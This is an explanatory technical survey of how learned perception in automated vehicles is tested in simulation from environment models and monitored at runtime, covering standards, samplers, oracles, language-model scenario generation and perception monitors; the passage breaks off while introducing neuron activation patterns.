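# Model-based testing and runtime monitoring of learned perception in automated driving

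## Learned perception and the two ways of checking it

An automated vehicle repeats the same steps as it drives. Sensors measure the surroundings, the perception module turns the measurements into a description of the road, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes to follow it. The perception module identifies objects, lanes and free space from camera images, radar returns and the point clouds of lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its core is usually a neural network, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of programming by hand.

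Such a network makes errors, and nobody has a complete specification of correct output against which to verify it. Two methods address these errors. Model-based testing generates driving scenes from an explicit model and runs the perception module on them before release. Runtime monitoring adds a second component to the vehicle that raises an alarm when there is reason to distrust the module's output. Software engineers used both methods long before cars had neural networks, and both rely on assumptions that don't hold for these networks.

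### What perception puts out, and how it goes wrong

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe the usual processing chain for a camera. The camera forms a digital image, a first step removes noise, the network makes its predictions, and a last step cleans them up, for instance by deleting the less probable of two overlapping boxes, to produce a list of objects. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe a system they built for a model car, in which each entry in the list holds the object's class, its height and width, its distance from the vehicle, the time of the measurement and a confidence value. The planner works from this list, so it will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from it.

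Cheng and colleagues count four ways in which the output for a single image can be wrong: a missed object, a phantom object, a wrong class (a pedestrian labelled as a car) and a wrong size. Wrong position should be added, since a box of the right class and size can still be in the neighbouring lane. Late detection shows only over a sequence of images. At 50 km/h, a car whose perception module processes ten images a second travels 1.4 metres between images and needs about 12 metres to stop under full braking at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the detector can miss at most the first five images for the car to stop in time, provided the brakes respond at once. Any monitor that is supposed to catch the miss has the same time limit.

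In a well-known case from 2016, Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, failed to detect the white side of an articulated lorry against a bright sky as the lorry turned across its path. Aslam and colleagues note that the system had by then completed more than 200 million kilometres of successful testing.

### Data in place of a specification

For ordinary safety-critical software, engineers specify what a component must do and then check it against that specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, presupposes that such a specification exists and is complete. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked how to specify pedestrian recognition. They argue that rules can only partly capture a human category of this kind, and that the rest has to come from examples. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*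 (2021) quotes the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", which excludes someone in a wheelchair, and concludes that data may sometimes be the only way to specify the function.

The labelled images therefore serve as a specification, but a poor one. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is a finite sample with no guarantee that it represents the rest, and dangerous cases tend to be rare. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) states the intuitive requirement that perception should detect all the elements that affect a control decision, and only those. Neither this requirement nor the data set is precise enough to express in a formal language.

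A missing specification limits testing much more than an unreadable network does. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the methods that ISO 26262 recommends by the strength of each recommendation and calculated what share remains usable. When there is a specification but no human can read the program, 97% of the testing methods and 26% of the verification methods remain usable. When the program is readable but there is no specification, the figures are 52% and 50%.

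Engineers write partial specifications. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, propose a detection range for each type of situation, with bounds on uncertainty and timing. Others write requirements for the data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a research system for pedestrian emergency braking. The system's training data exclude heavy snowfall, because it is not meant to drive in those conditions, and each pedestrian image shows exactly one person. Companies seem to specify perception more loosely. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that precise specifications for every function are hard to write and described working with high-level metrics for safety, performance and comfort.

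### Insufficient, but not broken

The automotive industry has separate standards for a camera with a cracked lens and a network that overlooks people in dark coats, although both can cause the same accident. ISO 26262 covers faults, meaning hardware that fails or software that departs from its design, and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers vehicles that behave dangerously without such a fault.

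The central term of ISO 21448 is functional insufficiency, which takes two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy. Either is harmless until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance of the scene, activates it. In the standard's example, an emergency-braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the weak classifier is the insufficiency. Tesla's white lorry fits the same pattern, since Aslam and colleagues report nothing that points to a broken part.

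Whether a limit matters depends on where and when the vehicle drives, so ISO ties the analysis to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, light and speed under which the system is meant to drive. Being unable to see in fog is an insufficiency for a car whose ODD includes fog, while a car whose ODD excludes fog has to detect the fog and stop driving.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the split because two frameworks with two vocabularies take extra work to keep consistent. Its more serious objection is about ISO 21448. Under ISO 21448, developers of highly automated vehicles are supposed to break down an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a verifiable performance target for each component, but the paper finds the standard vague about how to do this. Perception testers need that component target. ISO's *Road vehicles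 — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends both standards to learned components, but according to Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, it also lacks specific guidance on getting from the vehicle level to the network. ISO has begun to revise ISO 21448, and the second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

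### Testing and monitoring before neural networks

Model-based testing goes back to the 1970s. It means deriving test cases from an explicit model of the system's required behaviour, of its environment, or of both. Utting, Pretschner and Legeard (2011), in *A taxonomy of model-based testing approaches*, divide the work into five steps:

1. Engineers build the model from the requirements. It must be simpler than the system, or checking the model would cost as much as checking the system.
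2. They choose a criterion for a good set of tests.
3. They turn the criterion into precise test goals.
4. A tool generates test cases that meet the goals.
5. An adaptor translates each abstract case into real input, runs it, and translates the output back for comparison.

For a traffic light controller, the model could be a diagram of the states (red, green, amber) and the permitted changes between them. The criterion could be that the tests reach every state or, more strictly, that they use every permitted change.

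The comparison in the fifth step needs a test oracle, the rule or reference that decides whether the output was right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates the idea with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Running it on 1900 is easy, but checking its answer, "no", requires knowing that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Utting and colleagues warn that a model of the environment alone gives only a weak oracle, because it describes the system's possible inputs but not its expected outputs. A test can then show little more than that the program did not crash.

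A runtime monitor, in the older sense, checks a running system against a written requirement. Nickovic, Brockmeyer and Teige (2019), in *Runtime Monitoring*, describe the procedure for automotive engineers. Someone translates the requirement into a formal language, and a tool turns it into a small program that reads the system's inputs and outputs over time and returns a pass, a fail, or a degree of satisfaction. In their example, automated valet parking, the monitor reads the positions and speeds of other objects and the position, speed and turning angle of the car. The monitor needs access to every signal named in the requirement, but it doesn't need a model of the system's internals.

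### What a network changes

Perception makes that last condition hard to meet. "Every pedestrian within 40 metres appears in the object list" is a reasonable requirement, but checking it requires knowing which pedestrians are really there, and no signal in the car carries that information. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a monitor in a car on the road cannot directly detect the errors they list and has to look for indirect signs, such as disagreement between sensors, objects that vanish from one image to the next, or unusual activity inside the network.

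In simulation, by contrast, the generator puts the pedestrian into the scene, so the pedestrian's class is known, and the size and position are known to the centimetre. ISO 21448 notes that a complete and objective scene can exist only in simulation. The warning about environment models is also much weaker for perception, because perception is meant to recover the environment, and a model of the environment already contains the expected output. How closely the simulated image resembles a real one remains an open question.

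Learned perception also lacks a finite list of input classes whose members are all treated alike. The leap-year function has four such classes: years not divisible by 4, years divisible by 4 but not by 100, years divisible by 100 but not by 400, and years divisible by 400. Because the program treats every year in a class alike, four well-chosen tests provide considerable evidence that it is correct. Images can be sorted by weather or light, but the network may treat two images of rainy evenings differently. Nolte and colleagues describe networks as so strongly nonlinear that a slight variation of the input can change the output significantly. A passed test is therefore firm evidence about the tested image but much weaker evidence about similar ones.

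Nolte and colleagues would not attribute all of these problems to learning. Situations that no developer foresaw are a problem for any automated vehicle on the open road, and a hand-written detector would also have no ground truth at runtime. In their account, the problems specific to networks are opacity, sensitivity to small changes, and the need to argue that a data set is sufficient. I see no reason to dispute this division, though in practice the two sets of problems occur together because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, developers often leave part of the ODD unwritten, so that only the collected data define it.

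### Who does what

Testing checks the perception system before release, and monitoring checks it afterwards. In a test campaign, engineers choose the scenes, can repeat them, and know the ground truth, but the campaign ends when the car goes on sale and covers only scenes that the model can express. A monitor checks the system on real scenes, including those that nobody modelled. However, it generates no inputs, and Nickovic and colleagues state explicitly that monitoring does not address coverage, so engineers often pair it with test generation. A monitor also checks only one drive at a time, so if it reports no violations on a sunny morning, that is no evidence of how the system will perform on a wet night.

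An alarm is useful only if the vehicle responds to it. This response, called the fallback, can be to brake, slow down, switch to another controller or ask the driver to take over. On the usual 0-to-5 scale of driving automation, a human can be responsible for the fallback up to level 3. From level 4 the system has to manage alone, and Aslam and colleagues point out that stopping immediately is not always safe, for example at high speed on a motorway.

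### An example, and three meanings of coverage

In an invented example, a car has a pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking, and its developers describe the ODD by five factors. Light, occlusion and clothing are among the features that Czarnecki and Salay want a specification of pedestrian detection to include, but the values and all the figures below are made up.

| Factor | Values | Number |
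|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, overcast, rain, fog, snow | 5 |
| Light | daylight, dusk, night with street lamps, night without | 4 |
| Clothing | light, dark, patterned, reflective | 4 |
| Occlusion | none, partial, heavy | 3 |
| Distance | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 metres | 6 |

These give 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 1,440 combinations. Testing each one once in simulation takes twelve hours at half a minute per test.

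Suppose the developers now report "90% coverage". They could mean any of three things.

Test coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions, combinations or network states that the tests have exercised. Here, 90% coverage means that the developers ran 1,296 of the 1,440 combinations. Coverage does not measure whether the detector passed, and it counts only combinations in the table, which does not include a person pushing a bicycle.

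Detection coverage is the probability that, when a hazardous error occurs, the monitor catches it in time. At 90% coverage, the monitor raises a timely alarm for nine out of ten pedestrians whom the detector dangerously misses. In the earlier calculation, an alarm after the sixth missed image would come too late to count. Coverage does not account for false alarms, so a monitor that sounded constantly would score 100%.

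Statistical coverage is the probability, under stated assumptions, that a prediction set contains the truth or that an error bound holds. Suppose the detector reports a range of distances instead of a single one, "between 28 and 33 metres". Coverage of 90% then means that

P(true distance lies in the reported range) ≥ 0.9.

The usual assumption is that new scenes come from the same distribution as the scenes used to set the width of the range. The probability is also an average over all encounters, so if 5% of them happen on unlit nights, the range could be wrong in every one of those and the overall figure could still hold. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detectors, accordingly leaves it to a separate statistical test to determine whether a performance target met under one condition is also met under another.

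None of the three percentages can be inferred from another. All 1,296 tests can pass while the monitor misses most of the remaining errors, and a valid range for the distance of detected pedestrians gives no information about pedestrians the detector did not report.

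## Generating perception tests from a model of the road environment

The 1,440 combinations in the pedestrian example are a coarse model of the road. They don't fix how fast the car is going, where exactly the pedestrian stands or what is at the kerb, and a simulator needs all of this before it can draw an image. Test generators therefore replace the table with a model that also covers positions and continuous quantities. They then repeat a loop:

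1. Engineers write the environment model. It lists the objects that can appear, the range of each property and the combinations to exclude.
2. They derive an abstract scene from it, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at dusk.
3. A sampler fills in concrete values. The van is now 18.2 metres ahead and the sun 3 degrees above the horizon.
4. A simulator renders the image that the car's camera would record.
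5. The perception module processes the image. In a closed-loop test the planner and controller act on its output, which changes the next image.
6. A test oracle judges the output or the whole drive.
7. The sampler picks the next scene, either blindly or on the basis of the results so far.

*TARGET* (Deng, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual names for the levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario adds parameter ranges, and a concrete scenario, the only kind that can run, gives every parameter a value. Engineers call the loop falsification when its purpose is to find a scene that violates a requirement.

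### Writing a scene as a probability distribution

Researchers at the University of California developed Scenic, a programming language for environment models. In Scenic style, with simplified names, the pedestrian example could look like this:

```
weather = Uniform('clear', 'overcast', 'rain', 'fog', 'snow')
light = Uniform('daylight', 'dusk', 'lit night', 'unlit night')
v = Range(8, 14)                      # speed of the car in m/s

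ego = Car on egoLane.centerline, with speed v
van = Van on parkingLane
spot = OrientedPoint ahead of ego by Range(10, 60)
Pedestrian right of spot by Range(2, 4),
    with clothing Discrete({'light': 4, 'dark': 4,
                            'patterned': 1, 'reflective': 1}),
    with behavior CrossRoad(Range(0.5, 2))

require weather != 'fog' or v <= 10
```

The car under test is `ego`. `Uniform` gives every listed value the same probability, `Range` draws a number uniformly from an interval, and `Discrete` assigns a weight to each value, so that four in ten pedestrians wear dark clothes. `on` places an object at a random point in a region. Whether the van hides the pedestrian depends on where the two are placed, since the program has no variable for occlusion.

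Without the last line, the probability of a scene would simply be the product of these independent draws. The `require` line conditions that product. If p(x) is the original density of a scene x, and C the set of scenes that meet the requirement, the program defines

p(x | C) = p(x) / P(C) for x in C, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to draw a scene and discard it if it breaks the requirement. This also makes fog rarer in the tests, although the engineer only wanted to limit speed. A drawn scene has a 20% chance of fog, but only a third of the speeds between 8 and 14 m/s are at or below 10 m/s, so the method discards two thirds of the fog scenes. Fog then makes up 0.067 / 0.867, or just under 8%, of the tests.

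As Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, objects can also have behaviours that respond to the simulation at each step, and a single program yields many different simulations. However, the weights are the engineers' assumptions rather than measurements. If a program assumes that one pedestrian in ten wears reflective clothing, a failure rate calculated from it holds only for roads where that is true.

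### Scoring near misses and steering the search

Some of the same researchers built VerifAI, a toolkit that draws scenes from a Scenic program, runs them in a simulator and evaluates the resulting drives. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) call the space it searches the abstract feature space. For the program above, this space has about ten dimensions, such as speed, distance and weather, and changing any of them produces another street scene. A camera image has millions of pixel values, and changing those at random mostly produces noise.

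VerifAI's passive samplers, which include random sampling and Halton sequences, don't use the results of earlier runs. Halton sequences spread points more evenly than random sampling does. The active samplers use earlier results, so they need a score that gives more information than pass or fail.

Take the requirement that the car stays at least 5 metres from every other road user. If d(t) is the distance to the nearest one at time t, the score is

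ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5).

A drive whose closest approach is 9 metres scores 4, one with 5.5 metres scores 0.5, and one with 3 metres scores −2, which is a violation because the score is negative. The first two drives pass, but the second is a much better place to look for a failure. In temporal logic, this score is called robustness, and VerifAI computes it automatically from a formal requirement. The network's loss can also be used as the score.

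The cross-entropy sampler uses the score as follows. It divides the range of each variable into N equal buckets, and every bucket starts with probability 1/N. For each variable the sampler draws a bucket and then a random value inside it. After a batch of runs, the standard cross-entropy method keeps the lowest-scoring runs, say the lowest tenth, and counts what share e_j of them fell into bucket j. The new probability of the bucket is

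p_j ← α·p_j + (1 − α)·e_j,

where α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old distribution survives. The method has its name because the shares e_j are exactly the probabilities that minimise the cross-entropy between the low-scoring runs and the sampler's distribution.

Suppose the pedestrian's distance is divided into five 10-metre buckets, each with probability 0.2. Of the ten worst runs in the first hundred, six had the pedestrian at 10 to 20 metres, three at 20 to 30 and one at 30 to 40. With α = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.4 for 10 to 20 metres, 0.25 for 20 to 30, 0.15 for 30 to 40 and 0.1 for each of the other two buckets. The next batch therefore contains, on average, twice as many pedestrians at 10 to 20 metres.

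Because the sampler updates each variable separately, it does not capture which values occur together. For example, a detector might fail on people in dark clothes on clear nights and people in light clothes on snowy days. If each kind makes up half of the worst runs, the sampler will assign probability one half to night, to dark clothes and to snow. It will then also draw combinations on which the detector works, such as dark clothes in daytime snow, and only a quarter of its draws will match one of the two weaknesses.

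It can also settle on the first weakness it meets. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore added a sampler that treats each bucket as an arm of a slot machine and picks the one with the largest value of

Q_j = μ_j + √(2 ln t / T_j),

where μ_j is the share of runs in bucket j that violated the requirement, T_j the number of visits to the bucket and t the number of runs so far. After 100 runs, a bucket with 10 violations in 50 visits has a value of 0.63. A bucket with no violations in 5 visits has 1.36 and comes next. In seven scenarios in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with 30 minutes of search for each, this sampler found slightly fewer violations than the cross-entropy sampler but spread them more widely.

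In a second experiment, five other vehicles drove towards the same junction as the car under test. When only a drive that came too close to all five counted as a failure, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures. When the bandit sampler received partial credit for each vehicle, in order of priority, it found drives that violated all five distances. The comparison changes both the sampler and the score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either, but a score that doesn't change until every requirement is violated gives any search little guidance.

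### Deciding whether the output was right

The simulator's list of objects is the most direct oracle. A test can compare it with the detector's output image by image and accept a detected box if, for instance, its overlap with the simulator's box is at least half of their combined area. This works for single images, needs no planner and shows which object the detector missed. However, it counts a missed pedestrian on the far pavement as much as one directly in front of the car. It also penalises the detector for missing a person completely hidden by thick fog or darkness, because the simulator still lists them.

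Real recordings usually come without labels, and there a metamorphic relation can serve as the oracle. It states how the output must change when the input changes in a known way. In general form, for an image x, a transformation T of images and the matching transformation S of outputs,

f(T(x)) ≈ S(f(x)).

If the image transformation T mirrors the image, the output transformation S mirrors the bounding boxes. If T adds light rain, S leaves the boxes unchanged. A pedestrian who disappears from the output after rain is added therefore reveals an error, even if nobody has labelled the image. However, the test doesn't catch a detector that misses the pedestrian both with and without rain, because its outputs still satisfy the relation. Someone also has to decide how much rain T can add before a change in the output is reasonable.

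In *Paracosm*, Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) present a framework whose test parameters alter the simulated world, and contrast it with tools that apply two-dimensional transformations to finished images. With a simulator, engineers can render the same street with a parked car in two different colours, and the shadows and reflections change along with the paint.

The third option is to place requirements on the whole drive. Dreossi and colleagues chose it because perception has no specification of its own, whereas the vehicle has requirements that are easy to write down, such as "keep a minimum distance". They tested a car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. They searched over the positions and orientations of all objects,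 the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. They found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car began the lane change too late and crashed.

A requirement on the drive filters out harmless perception errors, which Majumdar and colleagues count as an advantage. But an error that is harmless in one drive may be dangerous in another. For example, a car that fails to detect a pedestrian for a second on an otherwise empty road could hit the pedestrian if it were 10 metres further on. Ground truth is therefore better for finding perception errors, and a requirement on the drive is best used to rank them by consequence.

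A test that checks only one requirement on the drive can also pass for the wrong reason, so Paracosm tests check both that the car has not collided and that it has moved. Majumdar and colleagues used both checks on a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, in 100 drives behind another car. If they had checked only for collisions, dense fog would have looked like the safest weather in the test, because none of the 49 drives in it ended in a collision, but in 15 of those drives the car had hardly moved.

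### A search for missed pedestrians

In *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, Bernhard (2024) examined how much steering the search helps in practice, using a comparison close to the pedestrian example. The tested system was YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, connected to an emergency brake in CARLA. Bernhard derived eight functional scenarios from the pedestrian tests of the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP. In these scenarios, the pedestrian crossed or walked along the road while the car went straight or turned. Within each scenario, the search could vary rain, fog, the position of the sun, and the pedestrian's starting point, speed, appearance and way of moving (walking, texting, crouching, limping, drunk or stumbling).

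The brake responded only when the detector found the real pedestrian, with a force equal to the detector's confidence. Bernhard did this so that a phantom detection couldn't save the car by accident. The score was the smallest time to collision during the drive,

(distance to the collision point − 2.5 m) / speed,

or zero after a collision, divided by one plus the number of false detections. A score of 0.1 seconds or less counted as a failure.

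Six search strategies each received 1,000 runs per scenario, 48,000 in all, at about half a minute per run. Random testing and pairwise testing, which covers every combination of values for any two variables, ignored the results. Evolutionary testing took scenes with bad scores and changed a few of their values. The other three fitted a regression model to the results so far, used it to predict the scores of untested scenes, ran the next 20 scenes and fitted the model again. Adding up the failures over all eight scenarios gives these totals:

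| Strategy | Failures in 8,000 runs | Scenarios without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13 | 4 |
| Pairwise | 9 | 4 |
| Evolutionary | 298 | 0 |
| Linear regression | 193 | 1 |
| Neural-network regression | 339 | 0 |
| Gaussian-process regression | 234 | 0 |

In one left-turn scenario, 1,000 random runs found no failures, while evolutionary testing found 91. Random testing can plausibly miss rare failures. If they fill 0.3% of the test space, 1,000 random draws miss all of them about one time in twenty.

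In 80 of the 91 failures, the sun was at the same 0.47 degrees above the horizon, and the pedestrian was nearly always slow. CARLA turns on the street lamps when the sun drops below zero degrees, so the street is dark when the sun is just above it. The search had found one defect repeatedly, with different clothes and gaits, which makes the number of failures less impressive. Whether a real street would show the same defect depends on when its lamps come on. The Gaussian-process search found this range of sun angles only once, because its smooth model averaged over it. The car had 1.29 seconds to spare in one run with the lamps on, and 1.03 seconds with a slightly higher sun, so the neighbouring scores gave no sign of the failures between them. Near-miss scores help when a detector's performance declines gradually, but it can also fail abruptly, as it did here.

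The failure threshold also combines the time to spare with the number of false detections. A drive with a comfortable 0.9 seconds to spare and nine false detections scores 0.09 and counts as a failure, although nobody was in danger. The four steered searches are good for debugging, but they are designed to concentrate on bad scenes, so the totals don't measure how often the detector would fail in traffic.

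Bernhard retrained the detector on images from the neural-network search. In four new scenarios on an unfamiliar map, the retrained detector failed 38 times, compared with 155 times for the original and 66 for a version retrained on images from random tests. Before retraining, Bernhard had to remove images in which the simulator listed a pedestrian no human could make out. A search for missed pedestrians moves towards such images, whose ground truth is correct but useless for retraining.

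### Tests from traffic rules and crash reports

These methods all require someone to write the scenario first. Dreossi and colleagues wrote a Scenic program by hand to recreate a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a driver turning left hit an automated car hidden from view by stopped traffic. Writing scenarios by hand is slow. Deng and colleagues cite a figure of about 260 lines to describe one car cutting into a lane in a standard scenario format. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to translate descriptions into scenario code.

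A language model can write a fluent scenario that differs from its source, so its output needs checking. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should fill in a small, structured description rather than write simulator code. Other tools then check the description for syntax, consistency and physical feasibility before anything runs. They present two systems as examples, TARGET for traffic rules and SAFE for crash reports.

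TARGET's description has four parts: the environment, the road network, the actors and the oracle. For the rule that a driver must give way when entering a through road, the oracle part would contain "yield". The test therefore includes its own criterion, which crash reports don't supply. The language model first drafts the description from the rule. In response to a second prompt, it compares the draft with the rule and corrects it. A third step replaces near-synonyms with the listed terms, for example "go straight" with "go forward". Ordinary software then searches a map for a suitable road and fills in a script.

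The final evaluation of *TARGET* covers 284 scenarios from 54 traffic rules and seven driving systems. It found 610 rule violations, collisions and timeouts, but developers confirmed only two as genuine issues, so the total mostly reflects symptoms rather than separate causes. At least one cause was in perception, since Deng and colleagues traced faulty drives by Autoware, an open-source driving system, to static objects that its perception module had missed.

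Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, start from reports in a US government crash database, each with a written summary and a sketch. A language model first identifies the type of road. The system then retrieves a worked example for that type and prompts the model for the full description, which the model checks against the report. On a random quarter of 50 reports, every field was correct in 80.0% of cases. Weather and time of day were always right, and most errors concerned the type of vehicle or its starting position. In one case, the model gave a car the wrong direction of travel because the sketch was blurry.

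The worked examples account for most of this accuracy, which fell to 10.3% without them. When Luo and colleagues also removed the self-check, accuracy was 12.8%, so the check brought no improvement without the examples. This matters for Zheng and colleagues' argument for *independent* checks. In both systems the syntax is easy to verify by other means, but the same language model that writes the description also checks whether it matches its source.

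SAFE produces demanding drives, reproducing on average 15 of the 50 crashes in one simulator, compared with 3 for an earlier language-model method. But Luo and colleagues attribute the weaknesses it exposed to decision-making and control. SAFE's grammar includes only vehicles as actors, with just eight words for the weather and two for the time of day. To test the pedestrian detector, engineers would have to add pedestrians, clothing and lighting to the grammar.

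A fixed description also yields only one or a few scenes. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) aims to turn crash reports into an extended form of Scenic in which details the reports don't specify remain random. This would connect the reports to the samplers described above. The pipeline inherits a problem from earlier attempts to generate Scenic code, which Luo and colleagues note produced programs with faulty syntax, or with correct syntax but an impossible scene.

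### Missing conditions, impossible tests and unreal images

A search can generate only the tests that its model of the environment can describe. The six ways of moving in Bernhard's study don't include using a wheelchair, so no sampler could have produced a test with a wheelchair user. Language models widen the vocabulary somewhat. TARGET lets the language model keep a term that is missing from its lists, such as a new traffic sign, but a simulator can render the sign only if somebody has built a model of it.

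The model can also generate scenes that couldn't occur in the real world. A sampler that sets each property independently will sometimes put a pedestrian inside a van unless constrained. Paracosm rejects scenes in which solid objects intersect, and a `require` statement in Scenic can exclude them. Contradictory weather, such as a blue sky with heavy rain and no puddles, is harder to exclude because nobody has a complete list of such contradictions.

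Some possible scenes are unfair tests of perception. The Scenic program above, for example, can place the pedestrian 10 metres ahead of a car that needs 12 metres to stop, and even a perfect detector could not prevent some of the resulting collisions. Engineers can exclude such scenes by requiring the pedestrian to be farther away than the stopping distance, which is v²/16 for the full braking assumed earlier. A more general remedy is to repeat each failed drive with the simulator's object list in place of the detector's output. If the car crashes again, perception was not the cause. In the BeamNG simulator, 87 of the 96 SAFE scenarios ended in a violation, and without such a rerun it is hard to know how many of those violations a flawless system would have avoided.

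The most serious doubt is whether results from simulated images hold for real ones. All the experiments described in this section ran in simulators, and a network can respond differently to a rendered street and a real one even if both look alike to a person. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) called the gap between simulated and real tests an emerging topic. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies, still listed it among both the limitations the studies discuss and the open research gaps.

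Researchers have tried three remedies, the most common of which is to train the network on simulated images. Majumdar and colleagues did so because many networks trained on real data work poorly in simulation, and Bernhard trained YOLOv5 on 3,000 random images from each simulated map. This makes the experiment possible, but the network tested is no longer the one in the car, and poor performance at dusk may come from the simulated training images. The results are therefore evidence about the search method rather than about the car's network.

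Another remedy is domain adaptation, in which a second network translates rendered images into a more realistic style, so the network under test can stay as it is. However, the translation is also learned, and it can blur a distant pedestrian or add one to a hedge, which makes the simulator's ground truth wrong. The third remedy is better rendering. Bernhard mentions Virtual KITTI, a synthetic version of a well-known driving data set, whose second edition improved on the graphics of the first. Better graphics make the images look more realistic to people, but a separate measurement is needed to tell whether the network's errors also become more realistic.

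Such a measurement has to compare errors scene by scene, because a detector can have the same average error rate in simulation and on a test track but fail in different scenes. Suppose engineers restage 40 simulated failures and 40 simulated passes on a test track, and the detector fails in 24 of the simulated failures and 4 of the simulated passes. In this invented example, 40% of the simulated failures were artefacts, which wastes debugging time, and 10% of the simulated passes were wrong, which is dangerous. The second figure takes more work to estimate precisely. Bernhard's random tests produced more than 600 passes for every failure, so even a small share of wrong passes would outnumber all the simulated failures.

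## Monitoring a perception network while the car drives

Because a car on the road has no ground truth, a runtime monitor computes a substitute for it, a score s(x) for the current input x that should be high when the perception module is likely to be wrong. It raises an alarm when

s(x) > τ.

Engineers choose the threshold τ before release, usually from recorded data. A lower threshold catches more errors but also makes the car brake or slow down more often for no reason. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, therefore advise engineers to state the requirement as two rates, such as catching 95% of the cases that matter with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

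### What a monitor can watch

Operating conditions are the easiest to check. A monitor of the operational design domain (ODD) reads the car's speed, its position or the rain sensor and compares each value with the limits written in the ODD. Because these limits are already specified, engineers can verify the monitor like ordinary software. It gives no warning of perception errors that occur within the ODD, and it can check only conditions that the car can measure.

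Other monitors examine the camera image before the perception network processes it. Simple ones measure brightness, contrast or noise and raise an alarm at values that were rare in the training images. More elaborate ones use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It learns to reconstruct images like those it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the simple measurements detect sensor defects and changes of light or weather but not subtler changes, such as a new kind of object. An autoencoder has a better chance of detecting those. However, two networks trained on the same data can learn different features, so the autoencoder may accurately reconstruct an image that the perception network misinterprets.

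A third group of monitors reads the activations, the values that the network's neurons produce as it processes an image. They compare these values with those recorded during training and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. Unlike input monitors, they reflect how the network processes the image. But engineers must choose which layer to watch, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines for that choice, because different layers and methods work best on different data sets. Retraining the network also makes the recorded values out of date.

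A monitor can use the network's output to detect possible errors in several ways. It can raise an alarm when the detector's confidence falls below a threshold, but networks are often confident when they are wrong, and a missed pedestrian has no confidence value. It can look for objects that appear and disappear from one image to the next, but this check doesn't catch a pedestrian missed in every image. It can also run the network several times, on slightly altered images or with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and measure how much the results vary. With ten runs per image, a camera that delivers ten images a second would require a hundred runs a second.

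A monitor can compare the perception module's output with data from another sensor. If lidar registers a solid object where the camera network reports none, the network may have missed it. The threshold for disagreement is a tolerance on position or size. The comparison works for geometry but hardly for object class, since lidar can detect an object at the kerb more easily than identify it. It also fails when both sensors miss the object, and a disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is right.

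*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem with a vote. Several different networks each produce an object list, and a monitor excludes any network that deviates from the others by more than a tolerance derived from a hazard analysis. A second monitor checks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a simpler method that doesn't use machine learning. This method groups lidar points into clusters and fits a rectangle to each vehicle and a cylinder to each pedestrian. The vote helps only if the networks make different mistakes. If none of their training sets includes wheelchair users, for example, they may all miss one, and the vote would not reveal the error.

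In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) survey monitors for a network's inputs, activations and outputs, and conclude that no single monitor can cover all the risks.

### Recording patterns of active neurons

The earliest method in their comparison is a monitor of activations by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. It uses a property of the common ReLU layer, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron in such a layer is therefore either on or off. If the layer's outputs are v₁, …, v_d, its activation pattern is the list of bits

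p_i = 1 if v_i > 0, and 0 otherwise.

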